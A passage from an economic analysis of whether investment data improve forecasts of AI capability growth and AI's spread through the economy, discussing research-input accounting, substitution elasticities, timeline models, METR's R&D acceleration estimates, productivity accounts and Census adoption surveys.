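yearly gain in A = θ × A^φ × R^λ

- A is algorithmic efficiency. If developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, A doubles.
- R is research input, the combined quantity of researchers' work and compute for experiments.
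- λ (lambda) measures how well research can proceed in parallel. If λ is 1, doubling R doubles the yearly gain. If λ is 0.5, doubling R raises the gain by only 41 percent, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work.
- φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects new discoveries. If φ is 1, a given research input raises A by the same percentage every year. If φ is lower, each further percentage gain is harder to find.
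- θ (theta) is a constant that covers everything else that makes research productive.

Existing knowledge here means whatever still helps someone build better models, including methods whose inventor has lost its customers to a rival.

Suppose φ is 0.5. Once A has quadrupled, the same research input produces only half the percentage gain that it used to, so a developer that wants steady progress has to keep increasing its research input. On a steady path, the two growth rates are related by:

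growth of A = λ / (1 − φ) × growth of R

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call λ / (1 − φ) the return to research. It relates growth in A to growth in research input, R, with both growth rates in log points. They put the return at about 1 for AI, on the rough assumption that A and R have each tripled every year. If it were 0.5, tripling R every year would raise A only 1.7-fold a year.

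A model's capability then depends on A and on the compute used to train it. An investment series would improve only the estimate of R, not the other parts of the forecast.

### Weighting inputs by their cost

To calculate the growth of R, Cunningham and colleagues use the rule that growth accountants apply to capital and labor:

growth of R = sum of (cost share × growth of input)

The rule assumes that developers spend their budgets efficiently. If a developer could speed up its research by moving a dollar from salaries to chips, it would keep moving money until the last dollar spent on each had the same effect. At that point, if compute is 70 percent of costs, 1 percent more compute gives 0.7 percent more research input. If developers misjudge what an input is worth, the cost shares reflect their beliefs instead of the true effects.

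In this invented example, a developer's compute grows threefold in a year, while its staff and data grow 1.5-fold.

| Input | Cost share | Growth | Growth in log points | Share × growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 70% | 3-fold | 1.10 | 0.77 |
| Staff and data | 30% | 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Combined | 100% | 2.4-fold | 0.89 | 0.89 |

After three years at these rates, compute has grown 27-fold and combined input about 14-fold. This difference wouldn't change a forecast if both series grow at constant rates. A forecaster could fit either one to past capability and get the same prediction, because the fitted effect of each unit of growth is smaller for the faster series.

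Forecasts based on compute alone and on combined input differ only if the inputs' growth rates change relative to each other. Suppose compute growth slows from threefold to twofold a year, while staff and data keep growing 1.5-fold. Measured in log points, growth falls by 37 percent for compute alone and by 32 percent for combined input. If capability had been rising by 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and gains are proportional to input growth, the forecast gain for next year is 8.8 points using compute alone and 9.5 points using combined input. This 0.7-point difference is smaller than the one-point gap that Cunningham and colleagues report between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

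The difference could be even smaller in practice. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that frontier developers' headcounts have grown two- to threefold a year and the stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. If staff and compute both grew threefold, combined input would also grow threefold, however the two are weighted. But those headcounts include sales and office staff, so the number of researchers may have grown at a different rate.

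A statistician could also adjust total research spending for the growth of input prices, which avoids the circularity of a deflator based on capability scores. But Cunningham and colleagues found no suitable price index, because compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. They also found no public data on developers' research spending over time.

### Can compute replace researchers?

Cost weights from one year are a poor guide to later years if researchers and compute can't easily replace each other. In the extreme case, every experiment needs one researcher and a fixed amount of compute. If compute then triples while staff grows 1.5-fold, the number of experiments can grow only 1.5-fold, and half of the chips sit idle. Adding more compute would have no effect, even if it made up 70 percent of costs.

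Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero in the extreme case and higher when the inputs can more easily replace each other. The table applies different elasticities to the growth rates in the example, starting from the same 70 percent weight on compute.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input after one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
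| 0.5 | 2.3-fold | 24-fold |
| 1 | 2.4-fold | 86-fold |
| 2.58 | 2.5-fold | 147-fold |

The elasticity hardly matters for a one-year forecast unless it is close to zero, but it matters a lot over five years. Statisticians can partly correct for this by updating the weights every year, because if researchers become the scarce input, their pay and their share of costs should rise. To make this correction in advance, a forecaster would have to predict those shares.

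Researchers know little about the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor in AI development. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1 in its main model, which keeps cost shares constant as compute gets cheaper. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity by measuring how much OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek increased compute per employee as compute became cheaper relative to wages, using 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024.

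The basic model gave an elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers of 2.58, which implies that one could easily replace the other. The second model accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as models grow, and it gave an elasticity of −0.10. In theory an elasticity of substitution can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and researchers can't replace each other at all. The two models therefore support opposite conclusions about whether a shortage of compute would hold back research.

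The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they relied on a news report about OpenAI in 2024 and assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute at every developer. The second model is supposed to measure the relationship between two inputs, one of which is the number of frontier experiments a developer could run, but under this assumption that number never changes. They also filled gaps in the wage data with figures from job advertisements and salary websites.

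Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be guesses, but the managers make decisions about staffing and compute as part of their job.

### A fit to five decades of data

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, came closest to applying national-accounts methods to AI progress. They took BEA's figures for American investment in computers, divided them by the price of computing speed, and built a capital stock with the perpetual inventory method. For labor, they counted people employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. They combined the two as:

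output = productivity × capital^0.2 × labor^0.8

The exponents come from official accounts. In the American research industry in 2017, pay was about 80 percent of value added, which left 20 percent for capital. Taking the exponents from a separate source was sensible because it left only one number, average productivity, to fit for each measure of output.

Douglas and Verstyuk compared this equation with data on AI papers, AI patents, chess ratings, two standard benchmarks, and their own index of 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets. The equation accounted for 93 percent of the variation in patents, 88 percent in papers, and between 66 and 79 percent in the other measures. Because it raises capital to the power 0.2, five doublings of capital produce one doubling of output. This explains why papers and patents doubled only about every ten years while computing capital doubled every two.

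These fits are less impressive than they look, since almost any two series that grow for decades will fit each other well. Douglas and Verstyuk compare their equation with a baseline in which output doubles every two years, which is easy to beat. They didn't set aside the later years to test whether the equation could have predicted them.

Machine-learning benchmarks also doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers did. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest this is partly because they assumed that AI research uses a constant share of all computing. Nvidia's revenue equaled 3 percent of American computer investment in 2010 and 18 percent in 2022, so AI's share of computing has probably grown a lot.

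The exponent of 0.2 is another likely cause. It describes research in general, where the main cost is pay, but AI developers' main cost is compute. With an exponent of 0.7 and no growth in staff, the same capital stock would imply that output doubles every 2.9 years. This fits the benchmarks well but the papers badly, so which weights look right depends largely on how output is measured.

Douglas and Verstyuk also found that almost all growth in the capital stock came from the falling price of computing rather than higher spending. Their result is therefore mainly evidence for counting computing power. It provides little evidence on whether a broader investment series that includes data and organizational capital would predict better.

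### What timeline models use

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach particular levels of capability. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of automation, combines a compute-based account of AI development with a model of economic growth. It calculates investment internally, including the extra cost of expanding quickly. Researchers could check that calculation against measured investment, since a model that gets this year's investment wrong will probably get later compute wrong.

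The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, simulates how compute, human researchers and AI assistance raise effective compute, and converts the result into an ECI score. In August 2026 it put the best score at 161, rising by 15 points a year. To estimate when AI could fully replace human programmers at a leading developer, it extrapolates three indicators: the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, how much AI speeds up programmers, and the leading developer's revenue.

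An investment series could improve this model in at least two ways. The group hadn't updated its input series since December 2025, and one of its forecasters had since come to expect higher capital spending. The model also has no separate input for data and assumes that progress in data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. Another forecaster guessed that modeling data properly would make the forecast dates slightly later. Spending on data could serve as a first measure of this input, although a dataset's cost is a poor measure of what it adds to capability.

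Progress soon outpaced the August forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the speedup. From these figures, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance.

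The update's forecasters all now expect that by some point in 2027, a developer would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They based this partly on extrapolating four trends, none of which measures investment. The trends include AI's skill at choosing experiments and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI performs. Their existing model gave a median date of February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched METR's estimate, and a later date when they also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026.

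The revision shows how much direct evidence about the pace of research can change a forecast. An investment series would be equally useful only if it signaled a change in that pace before the change appeared in the models' scores.

### Investment that follows expectations

AI developers pay for much of their research with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues note that budgets depend largely on what investors expect, not on current revenue. When investors expect a breakthrough, they provide money before it happens, so investment can rise before capability improves without causing the improvement.

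Suppose a developer discovers in January that a new training method works well in small experiments. It shows the results to investors, raises $10 billion in March, and releases a much better model in September. An analyst would see investment jump six months before capability, although the developer might have released nearly the same model on its old budget.

AI progress also increases revenue, which companies can spend on more compute. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in 2026. The AI Futures Project found that the leading developer's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Investment and capability are therefore correlated partly because greater capability leads to more investment.

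This isn't necessarily a problem for an ordinary forecast. Investors may know things the public doesn't, and investment data that reflects their knowledge can be a useful early signal. It becomes a problem when investment changes for reasons unrelated to AI progress. If interest rates rose and investors halved their funding, a forecaster relying on the past correlation would predict a sharp slowdown in progress. That would be right if money had been driving progress, but too pessimistic if investors had mostly been anticipating it. Data from a single long boom can't distinguish the two explanations.

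The same uncertainty affects estimates of what a limit on research spending would do. Correlations between research inputs and output can't establish that effect, because managers change inputs when they learn that research is going well. Douglas and Verstyuk took their exponents from the accounts to avoid this problem. But cost shares also depend on expectations. If developers buy too many chips because they overestimate what chips will achieve, compute gets too much weight.

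It would help to study changes in investment that are unrelated to research prospects. For example, an analyst could compare two similar developers, one of which must wait six months for a grid connection to its new data center. If the delayed developer falls behind by about as much as expected from its missing compute, the compute probably matters. Such cases are rare, though, and a delayed developer may rent chips elsewhere.

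### When AI does the research

Cost shares also become harder to interpret when AI does part of the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two effects of better technology. Greater efficiency lets a developer get more AI research work from the same compute, while greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

Suppose a research project consists of 100 tasks, all of them necessary. A human costs $1 per task, and at first AI does too.

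| | Tasks done by AI | Cost of AI | Cost of people | AI's cost share | Projects per $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | $40 | $60 | 40% | 1.0 |
| AI becomes ten times cheaper | 40 | $4 | $60 | 6% | 1.6 |
| AI learns 50 more tasks | 90 | $9 | $10 | 47% | 5.3 |

AI makes research more productive at both steps, but its cost share falls sharply at the first and rises sharply at the second. A forecaster therefore can't tell from the cost share alone whether AI's contribution is growing.

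A good price index for AI work would capture the tenfold price cut. It would miss most of the gain at the second step, where AI becomes able to do work that only people could do before, because no price changes. Since the budget is $100 throughout, investment measured in dollars would stay the same while research output rose more than fivefold.

The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months, according to a July 2026 company statement that Cunningham and colleagues quote. The share must have started at 1 percent or less. When an input grows this fast, measured growth in total research input depends heavily on which period's cost shares a statistician uses as weights. Suppose a developer raises its monthly spending on AI coding from $1 million to $100 million, while its other spending stays at $999 million and prices don't change. Its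 research input grows by 0.5 percent with the starting shares, 52 percent with the final shares, and 24 percent with the average of the two, which growth accountants usually use.

Cost shares and staff surveys also give different estimates of AI's contribution. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that for AI research work, one extra ECI point is worth roughly as much as running 16 to 35 percent more AI. If AI accounts for a tenth of research costs, one extra point should then raise research input by 1.5 to 3 percent. But Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which Cunningham and colleagues convert into 9 percent per point. Cost shares would give 9 percent only if AI accounted for 30 to 60 percent of research costs, and no developer publishes the actual share.

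The survey is probably the less reliable of the two. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it covers only engineers' work, not research as a whole. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

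METR's November assessment used better evidence, including internal data on staff, compute and benchmark results. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent attributed to AI.

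Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the speedup. But developers also use compute for research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic had a strong reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles the effective amount of labor and the developer also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, whereas the increase in labor alone would have raised it by 46 percent. On this argument, AI's own share of the acceleration is less than half.

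This is the best case so far for tracking research spending, although tracking research compute would work as well. But Tadepalli's argument depends on Anthropic's incentives, and confirming it would require the company's research compute figures.

An investment series would be least useful if AI progress became self-sustaining, because capability could then accelerate with no growth in staff or compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would require each extra ECI point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate the actual effect at 9 percent, but that is an average since early 2025, and they think the effect has been increasing.

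### A fair test

A fair test would measure how much an investment series improves forecasts made with the information available at the time:

1. Choose a past date, such as the end of 2024, and collect only the figures that were public then, without later corrections.
2. Forecast the best ECI score a year later in three ways: from the trend in scores alone, from the trend and compute, and from the trend, compute and investment.
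3. Adjust investment for input prices, so that no capability score enters the series.
4. Compare each forecast with the actual score, then move the starting date forward and repeat.

The third forecast could use this equation:

gain in score = a + b × growth of compute + c × growth of investment

The forecaster estimates a, b and c from data before the starting date. The first forecast uses only a, and the second leaves out the last term. The investment series is useful if including it lowers the average forecast error, for example from 4 points to 3, but not if it lowers the error only for the years used to estimate the equation.

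A test that uses only the figures public at the time is much harder for investment to pass than for compute, because official spending figures come out much later than chip estimates. An investment series might explain AI progress in 2025 very well in hindsight but still have been useless to anyone making a forecast that year.

AI capability is also hard to measure, since new benchmark results can change the ECI scores of old models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Researchers testing whether investment data improves forecasts would have to choose their capability measure in advance. Otherwise, they could pick whichever one made the investment data look most useful.

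No one appears to have published a test of whether investment measures improve forecasts of AI capability. Douglas and Verstyuk fitted their equation to past data, and the AI Futures Project has scored its own predictions without comparing different inputs. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as the group's *AI 2027* scenario had predicted. With more data, they later raised this to about 75 percent. Because scores can change this much within months, a small difference between two forecasting methods could easily disappear or reverse.

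There are also too few years of data. Frontier models released between early 2023 and late 2026 allow at most three one-year forecasts that don't overlap. An investment series with no useful information and an even chance of improving each forecast would improve all three by luck one time in eight. Testing each developer separately would add cases, but few developers publish their research spending, and a new method or a chip shortage can affect several at once.

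Forecasters could avoid hindsight by publishing predictions now, made with and without investment data, and scoring them each year. If they began in December 2026, the predictions that use investment data would have to be more accurate five years in a row, through the end of 2031, before the chance of doing so by luck fell below 5 percent.

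## Can investment measures improve forecasts of AI's spread through the economy?

In principle, investment measures should forecast AI's diffusion better than its capabilities, because firms have to spend money on AI, and on reorganizing around it, before it changes how they work. In practice, a survey that the US Census Bureau runs every two weeks has given earlier warning of diffusion than the investment figures, which come out much later and leave out most reorganization. The investment figures are also easy to misread, because AI's share of income can fall while firms use more AI.

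### Two signs of diffusion

In their two-sector model, Bontadini and colleagues look for two signs that AI is spreading from the upstream sector, which makes AI capital, to the downstream sector, which uses it. One is a fall in the user cost of AI capital, and the other is a change in the share of income that AI capital earns. They calculate user cost from the price of the asset:

user cost = price × (required return + depreciation + yearly fall in relative price)

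The last term accounts for the money an owner loses by holding an asset whose price is falling. (The draft puts a minus sign before this term, but its definitions imply a plus.) If an AI system costs 100, its owner requires a return of 10 percent, it depreciates by 20 percent a year, and its price falls by 30 percent a year relative to other prices, then its user cost is 60. A year later, a new system of the same quality costs 70 and has a user cost of 42, so the price and the user cost have both fallen by 30 percent.

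If both sectors grow steadily, the relative price falls each year by roughly the difference between their productivity growth rates. A falling price is therefore evidence of progress upstream. It's also an early sign of diffusion because it shows how much AI other firms could afford, but it doesn't show how much they use.

### How a price fall changes AI's share of income

The effect on the income share depends on the elasticity of substitution, which here measures how easily AI capital can replace labor:

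1. The user cost of AI capital falls by 1 percent, while wages stay the same.
2. Firms use more AI for each hour of labor. If the elasticity is σ, the increase is about σ percent.
3. AI's income is the quantity used multiplied by the user cost. Relative to wages, it therefore changes by about σ − 1 percent.

When the user cost of AI falls, AI's share of income rises if the elasticity is above one and falls if it is below one. In the table, AI capital starts with 10 percent of income and labor with 90 percent, and then the user cost of AI halves.

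| Elasticity of substitution | AI used per hour of labor | AI's share of income afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | 7.3% |
| 1 | 2 times as much | 10% |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 18.2% |

Firms use more AI in all three cases, so a falling share doesn't mean they are giving up on it. A forecaster who sees only the share needs either an estimate of the elasticity or a good price index to tell whether AI is spreading.

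Bontadini and colleagues think the elasticity is probably low, because firms have to combine many tasks to produce anything. Suppose an insurer pays $60 for AI to do the paperwork on a claim and $40 for a person to inspect the damage. If the cost of the AI falls to $6, its share of the total cost drops from 60 to 13 percent, but the insurer still needs as many inspectors per claim.

### Where digital capital earns its income

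No official data exist on the income earned by AI capital, so Bontadini and colleagues measured the income share of digital capital as a whole, which consists of computers, communications equipment, software and research on software. Their data cover American nonfarm business from 1987 to 2024. The share going to software and software research has risen sharply since 2017.

Most of this rise occurred in the industries that produce software. The share rose only slightly in other industries, and that increase came mainly from manufacturers and research companies doing more of their own software research. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that AI and other software had mostly enriched their producers and spread little.

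But they leave out the digital capital that other industries rent through the cloud. When Bontadini and colleagues added those cloud payments back as rent on this "shadow capital", the share rose noticeably in those industries, narrowing their gap with software producers.

They call this adjustment a lower bound because it leaves out some investment in AI models. That description is reasonable for digital capital, but the adjustment could easily be too large for AI. It is based on market research figures that don't separate AI from ordinary computing, so a retailer's move of its payroll system to the cloud would count as evidence that AI is spreading.

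In a companion paper, Bontadini and colleagues attribute half of the 2 percent annual growth in American labor productivity between 2017 and 2024, or about 1 percentage point a year, to software and software research. They conclude that AI is already having a material effect on official productivity figures. The evidence that software raised productivity is much stronger than the evidence that AI did, because most of the period came before ChatGPT and the data include every kind of program.

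### What cheaper digital capital might do

To estimate the elasticity of substitution, Bontadini and colleagues compared changes in prices and cost shares across nine industries in the United States and eleven European countries. They used averages for 1998–2007 and 2011–2019, and left out the information industry because substitution might follow a different pattern there. In models with only two inputs, they estimated an elasticity of 0.54 between capital and labor and 0.39 between software and all other inputs.

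They then divided capital into digital capital, other equipment and buildings, and other intangibles. With more than two inputs, a change in one price can affect firms' use of all of them. They therefore used the Morishima elasticity, which measures how the ratio of two inputs changes when the price of one changes and firms adjust everything else. The elasticities were all between 0.38 and 0.89. When digital capital becomes 10 percent cheaper, for example, firms use about 6 percent more of it relative to labor, so spending on it falls relative to the wage bill.

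Bontadini and colleagues used these estimates to simulate 40 years of cost shares:

- If prices keep changing as they did in 2011–2019, labor's share falls slightly and the share of other intangibles rises.
- If digital capital becomes 10 percent cheaper every year, its share falls to zero within 30 years and labor's share rises.
- If digital capital becomes 20 percent cheaper and other intangibles 10 percent cheaper every year, the shares of both fall and labor's share rises further.

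At a share of zero, firms still use computers, but computers have become so cheap that they hardly matter in total costs, much as food now takes a small part of spending in rich countries. The share reaches exactly zero only because the equation subtracts a similar amount each year, so the date shouldn't be taken literally.

The estimates also rely on data from 2011–2019, when digital capital became only 0.6 percent cheaper a year. The simulations assume prices fall at least 16 times as fast. The tables give no margins of error for the elasticities, and the estimates are probably too low because the data omit some cloud payments.

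AI could also change which tasks need people. The insurer keeps its inspectors only until a model can assess damage from photographs. Bontadini and colleagues accept that the elasticities could then rise above one, which would reverse the result for labor. They give the example of online retail, where companies such as Amazon changed how selling works instead of just replacing some inputs in ordinary shops.

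Recent spending already fits the simulations poorly. Token prices have fallen quickly, yet Todd estimates that frontier companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025. If firms had used AI only to do the same tasks more cheaply, and substitution were as limited as in the older data, spending on AI should have fallen. The most likely explanation is that better models attracted new users and were applied to new tasks. However, AI is still a small part of all digital capital, so the simulated decline could still happen for digital capital as a whole.

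### AI-intensive industries in the official accounts

Economists can also look for signs of AI's spread in productivity data. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, compared industries that used AI relatively heavily with the rest of the American private sector. They used Census surveys to rank 19 sectors by the share of firms using AI in 2022, and classed the top quarter as AI-intensive. They then used a difference-in-differences method to test whether growth in those sectors' industries changed differently after 2021 from growth in other industries.

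The table gives average growth in percent a year for total factor productivity (TFP) and for labor productivity, which is output per hour worked.

| | TFP, AI-intensive | TFP, others | Labor productivity, AI-intensive | Labor productivity, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2021 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 2.91 | 1.24 |
| 2022–2023 | 2.01 | −0.41 | 2.99 | 0.02 |
| Change | +1.26 | −0.88 | +0.08 | −1.22 |

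Total factor productivity growth rose by 1.26 points in AI-intensive industries and fell by 0.88 points elsewhere, so the estimated effect is about 2.1 percentage points a year. AI-intensive industries also used less labor and fewer purchased services than expected. In a follow-up, *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, Highfill and Samuels found that AI intensity was associated with lower prices for customers, partly because of lower labor and materials costs.

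About two-fifths of the TFP effect comes from the slowdown in other industries. Nearly all of the labor productivity effect comes from that slowdown, since growth in AI-intensive industries hardly changed. The method assumes that without AI, growth would have changed by the same amount in both groups. That assumption is hard to accept for these two years, because the economy was still recovering from the pandemic, which affected restaurants very differently from software companies.

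The effect is also suspiciously large. Only 5.2 percent of firms reported using AI in 2022, and a sector needed a rate of just over 7 percent to count as AI-intensive. If AI users produced a tenth of an industry's output, they would need about 21 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year to raise the industry's growth by 2.1 points.

Highfill and Samuels tested another assumption about timing by classifying sectors by their AI use in 2018. The estimated effect on TFP fell to 0.9 points, with a standard error of 1.0, so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. The labor saving remained. The 2018 list of sectors differs from the 2022 list only in having finance and insurance instead of educational services. A result that changes this much when one sector is replaced is weak evidence that AI had raised productivity by 2023.

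An investment series would also have missed the effect, if it was real. The contributions of software and research capital to growth in AI-intensive industries didn't change significantly relative to other industries, and the contribution of computer and communications equipment fell. Firms may have been renting AI or getting it as part of other software.

In April 2026, BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics extended their joint industry production account to 2024. The table shows figures from BEA (2026) for contributions to American economic growth, in percentage points a year.

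| Source of growth | 1997–2021 | 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Research | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Computers and communications equipment | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Other capital | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Labor | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| TFP | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Total growth | 2.28 | 2.68 |

Software and research together contributed 0.53 percentage points a year to growth after 2021, up from 0.31 before. An analyst looking for AI in intangible investment would have seen this increase, but couldn't have told how much of it was AI. Faster growth in labor input accounts for the economy's acceleration, and TFP growth slowed slightly.

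BEA also found that TFP grew faster than the national average in nine of the eleven AI-intensive industries between 2021 and 2024. It used Highfill and Samuels's list of industries and mostly the same years, so this provides little independent confirmation. One of the eleven is real estate, where problems in measuring owner-occupied housing may distort the figures. BEA does not claim that AI caused the faster growth.

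### How missing organizational capital delays and hides diffusion

In the two-sector model, firms can't benefit fully from cheaper AI until they reorganize, so the pace of diffusion depends partly on spending that is missing from official investment figures. In an invented example, an industry redesigns a tenth of its work around AI each year. Using AI for all of its work would cost 100 in the first year and 40 percent less each year after that.

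| Year | Work redesigned around AI | Cost of using AI for all work | Actual spending on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 2 | 20% | 60 | 12 |
| 3 | 30% | 36 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 40% | 21.6 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 13.0 | 6.5 |

In a hypothetical case, AI use grows at a constant rate, but prices fall so quickly that spending on AI peaks in the second year. An analyst could recover the true path of AI use by dividing spending by an accurate price index. If the index understated the price decline, showing only 20 percent a year, AI use would appear to stall at about 17 percent of the work in the third and fourth years and then decline. Published estimates of how fast AI prices fall differ by more than this error.

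The delay comes from the redesign work. If the industry began to redesign 20% of its work each year, AI would spread twice as fast even if AI prices stayed the same. Managers would have to plan the redesign and retrain staff beforehand, so a good measure of organizational investment could show the acceleration before AI use rose. This is the best argument for using intangible capital to forecast diffusion. However, the usual estimates assume that managers always spend the same share of their time on reorganization, so those estimates would not show the change.

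The productivity J-curve adds to the problem, because official productivity figures can look worst just when firms are investing most in reorganization.

### How much could GDP be missing?

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI's missing contribution to American growth was at most 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. This upper bound assumes that every improvement in AI services passed directly into final output. Under that assumption, a law firm that got 16 times as much AI work for each dollar would turn all of it into legal services that its clients valued.

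The true figure is probably far lower. Total growth averaged 2.7 percent a year in 2021–2024, so another 4 points would have more than doubled it. Most executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey had also seen no effect on their firms' productivity. Korinek and McKelvey don't claim that mismeasured AI is yet large enough to change the headline figures much.

They expect this to become a bigger problem. Better computer chips raised output mainly by helping people work, so the number of workers and their hours limited the gain. AI could replace some of those workers. Its price might then depend on the wages it saves instead of the price of last year's model, and might fall more slowly. Falling prices would then be a weaker sign of diffusion for forecasters just as AI began to affect the whole economy.

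Investment can also overstate AI's spread, because building data centers raises GDP before anyone uses them. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centers and related spending accounted for about 90 percent of American growth in the first half of 2025. The contribution is much smaller after subtracting imported equipment. Productivity grew by about 1.9 percent that year, slightly below its long-run average.

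*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, uses capital spending to forecast growth. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion in 2025. According to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*, their paper projects $755 billion for 2026 and $1.09 trillion for 2027. Wachter and Wachter calculated that a productivity boom would have to raise the AI sector's productivity about 2.7-fold to make such spending worthwhile. In their model, a 50 percent chance of a boom in each of two years raises average economic growth from 2 to 7 percent.

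This is a useful way to work out what the companies must believe, but the forecast can be no more accurate than those beliefs. The model is also frictionless, so it leaves out the slow reorganization that will probably determine when the rest of the economy benefits.

### Adoption surveys as a rival indicator

A forecaster can also ask firms whether they use AI. The Census Bureau sends its survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

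The share had reached about 10 percent when the Bureau widened the question in November 2025. Under the wider question, it rose from 17.3 percent that month to 24.6 percent in the survey period that ended on October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Use is much more common in large companies, averaging 40.7 percent over six surveys among firms with at least 250 employees, according to Willison's chart of the October 22 data.

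The Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months, so the survey includes a forecast. At the start of 2025, around 9 percent of firms planned to use AI, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that actual use had reached that level by the end of June. The forecast from the third quarter of 2023 was less accurate. TechInformed, reporting on a BEA working paper, notes that firms' answers implied the share using AI would rise by more than 25 percent in six months, but it rose by only 14 percent. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20 percent of firms expected to use AI, and just over 21 percent did by the second quarter of 2026.

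These results are encouraging, but a simple extrapolation of past adoption might have done almost as well over six months. The survey can also be misleading. In September 2025, a widely shared chart of Census data appeared to show large companies using AI less, but the series based on the new question has risen steadily since it began.

Other sources give very different levels:

- In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), Census researchers found that 18 percent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32 percent if each firm counts in proportion to its employees.
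- Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.
- The executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues gives 69 percent of firms.
- St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half in September 2026. It uses payments data from the financial software company Ramp, whose customers aren't a random sample of American firms.

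All of these measure how many firms or people use AI, but give little information about how much they use it. As Goldschlag points out, a business that needs AI to make its product and one that uses it only for customer service both count as users. Yotzov and colleagues found that the executives they surveyed used AI for an average of just 1.5 hours a week. In the Census survey of late 2025 and early 2026, 95.7 percent of firms said AI had not changed their total employment.

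### Which would have given earlier warning?

Official investment and productivity data lose mainly because of their delay.

| Indicator | Latest period covered | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey of AI use and plans | Two weeks to October 4, 2026 | Within weeks |
| Technology companies' capital spending | Latest quarter | Within weeks |
| Industry production account | 2024 | April 2026 |
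| Digital capital's share of income | 2024 | April 2026 |
| Highfill and Samuels's productivity estimates | 2023 | February 2026 |

Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 wanted to predict what share of firms would use AI by the summer. The Census survey pointed to about 9 percent, which turned out to be right. Rising capital spending and falling token prices both suggested that adoption would grow, but not by how much or when. The production account had no figures for 2024 yet, and its figures for earlier years didn't separate AI from other software.

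Prices and hardware spending can change before firms make plans, so they are better suited to forecasts several years ahead, when firms' six-month plans are no help. But they would probably not have predicted the jump in business use after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, because it came from a new product. The Census Bureau also hadn't yet begun asking firms about AI every two weeks.

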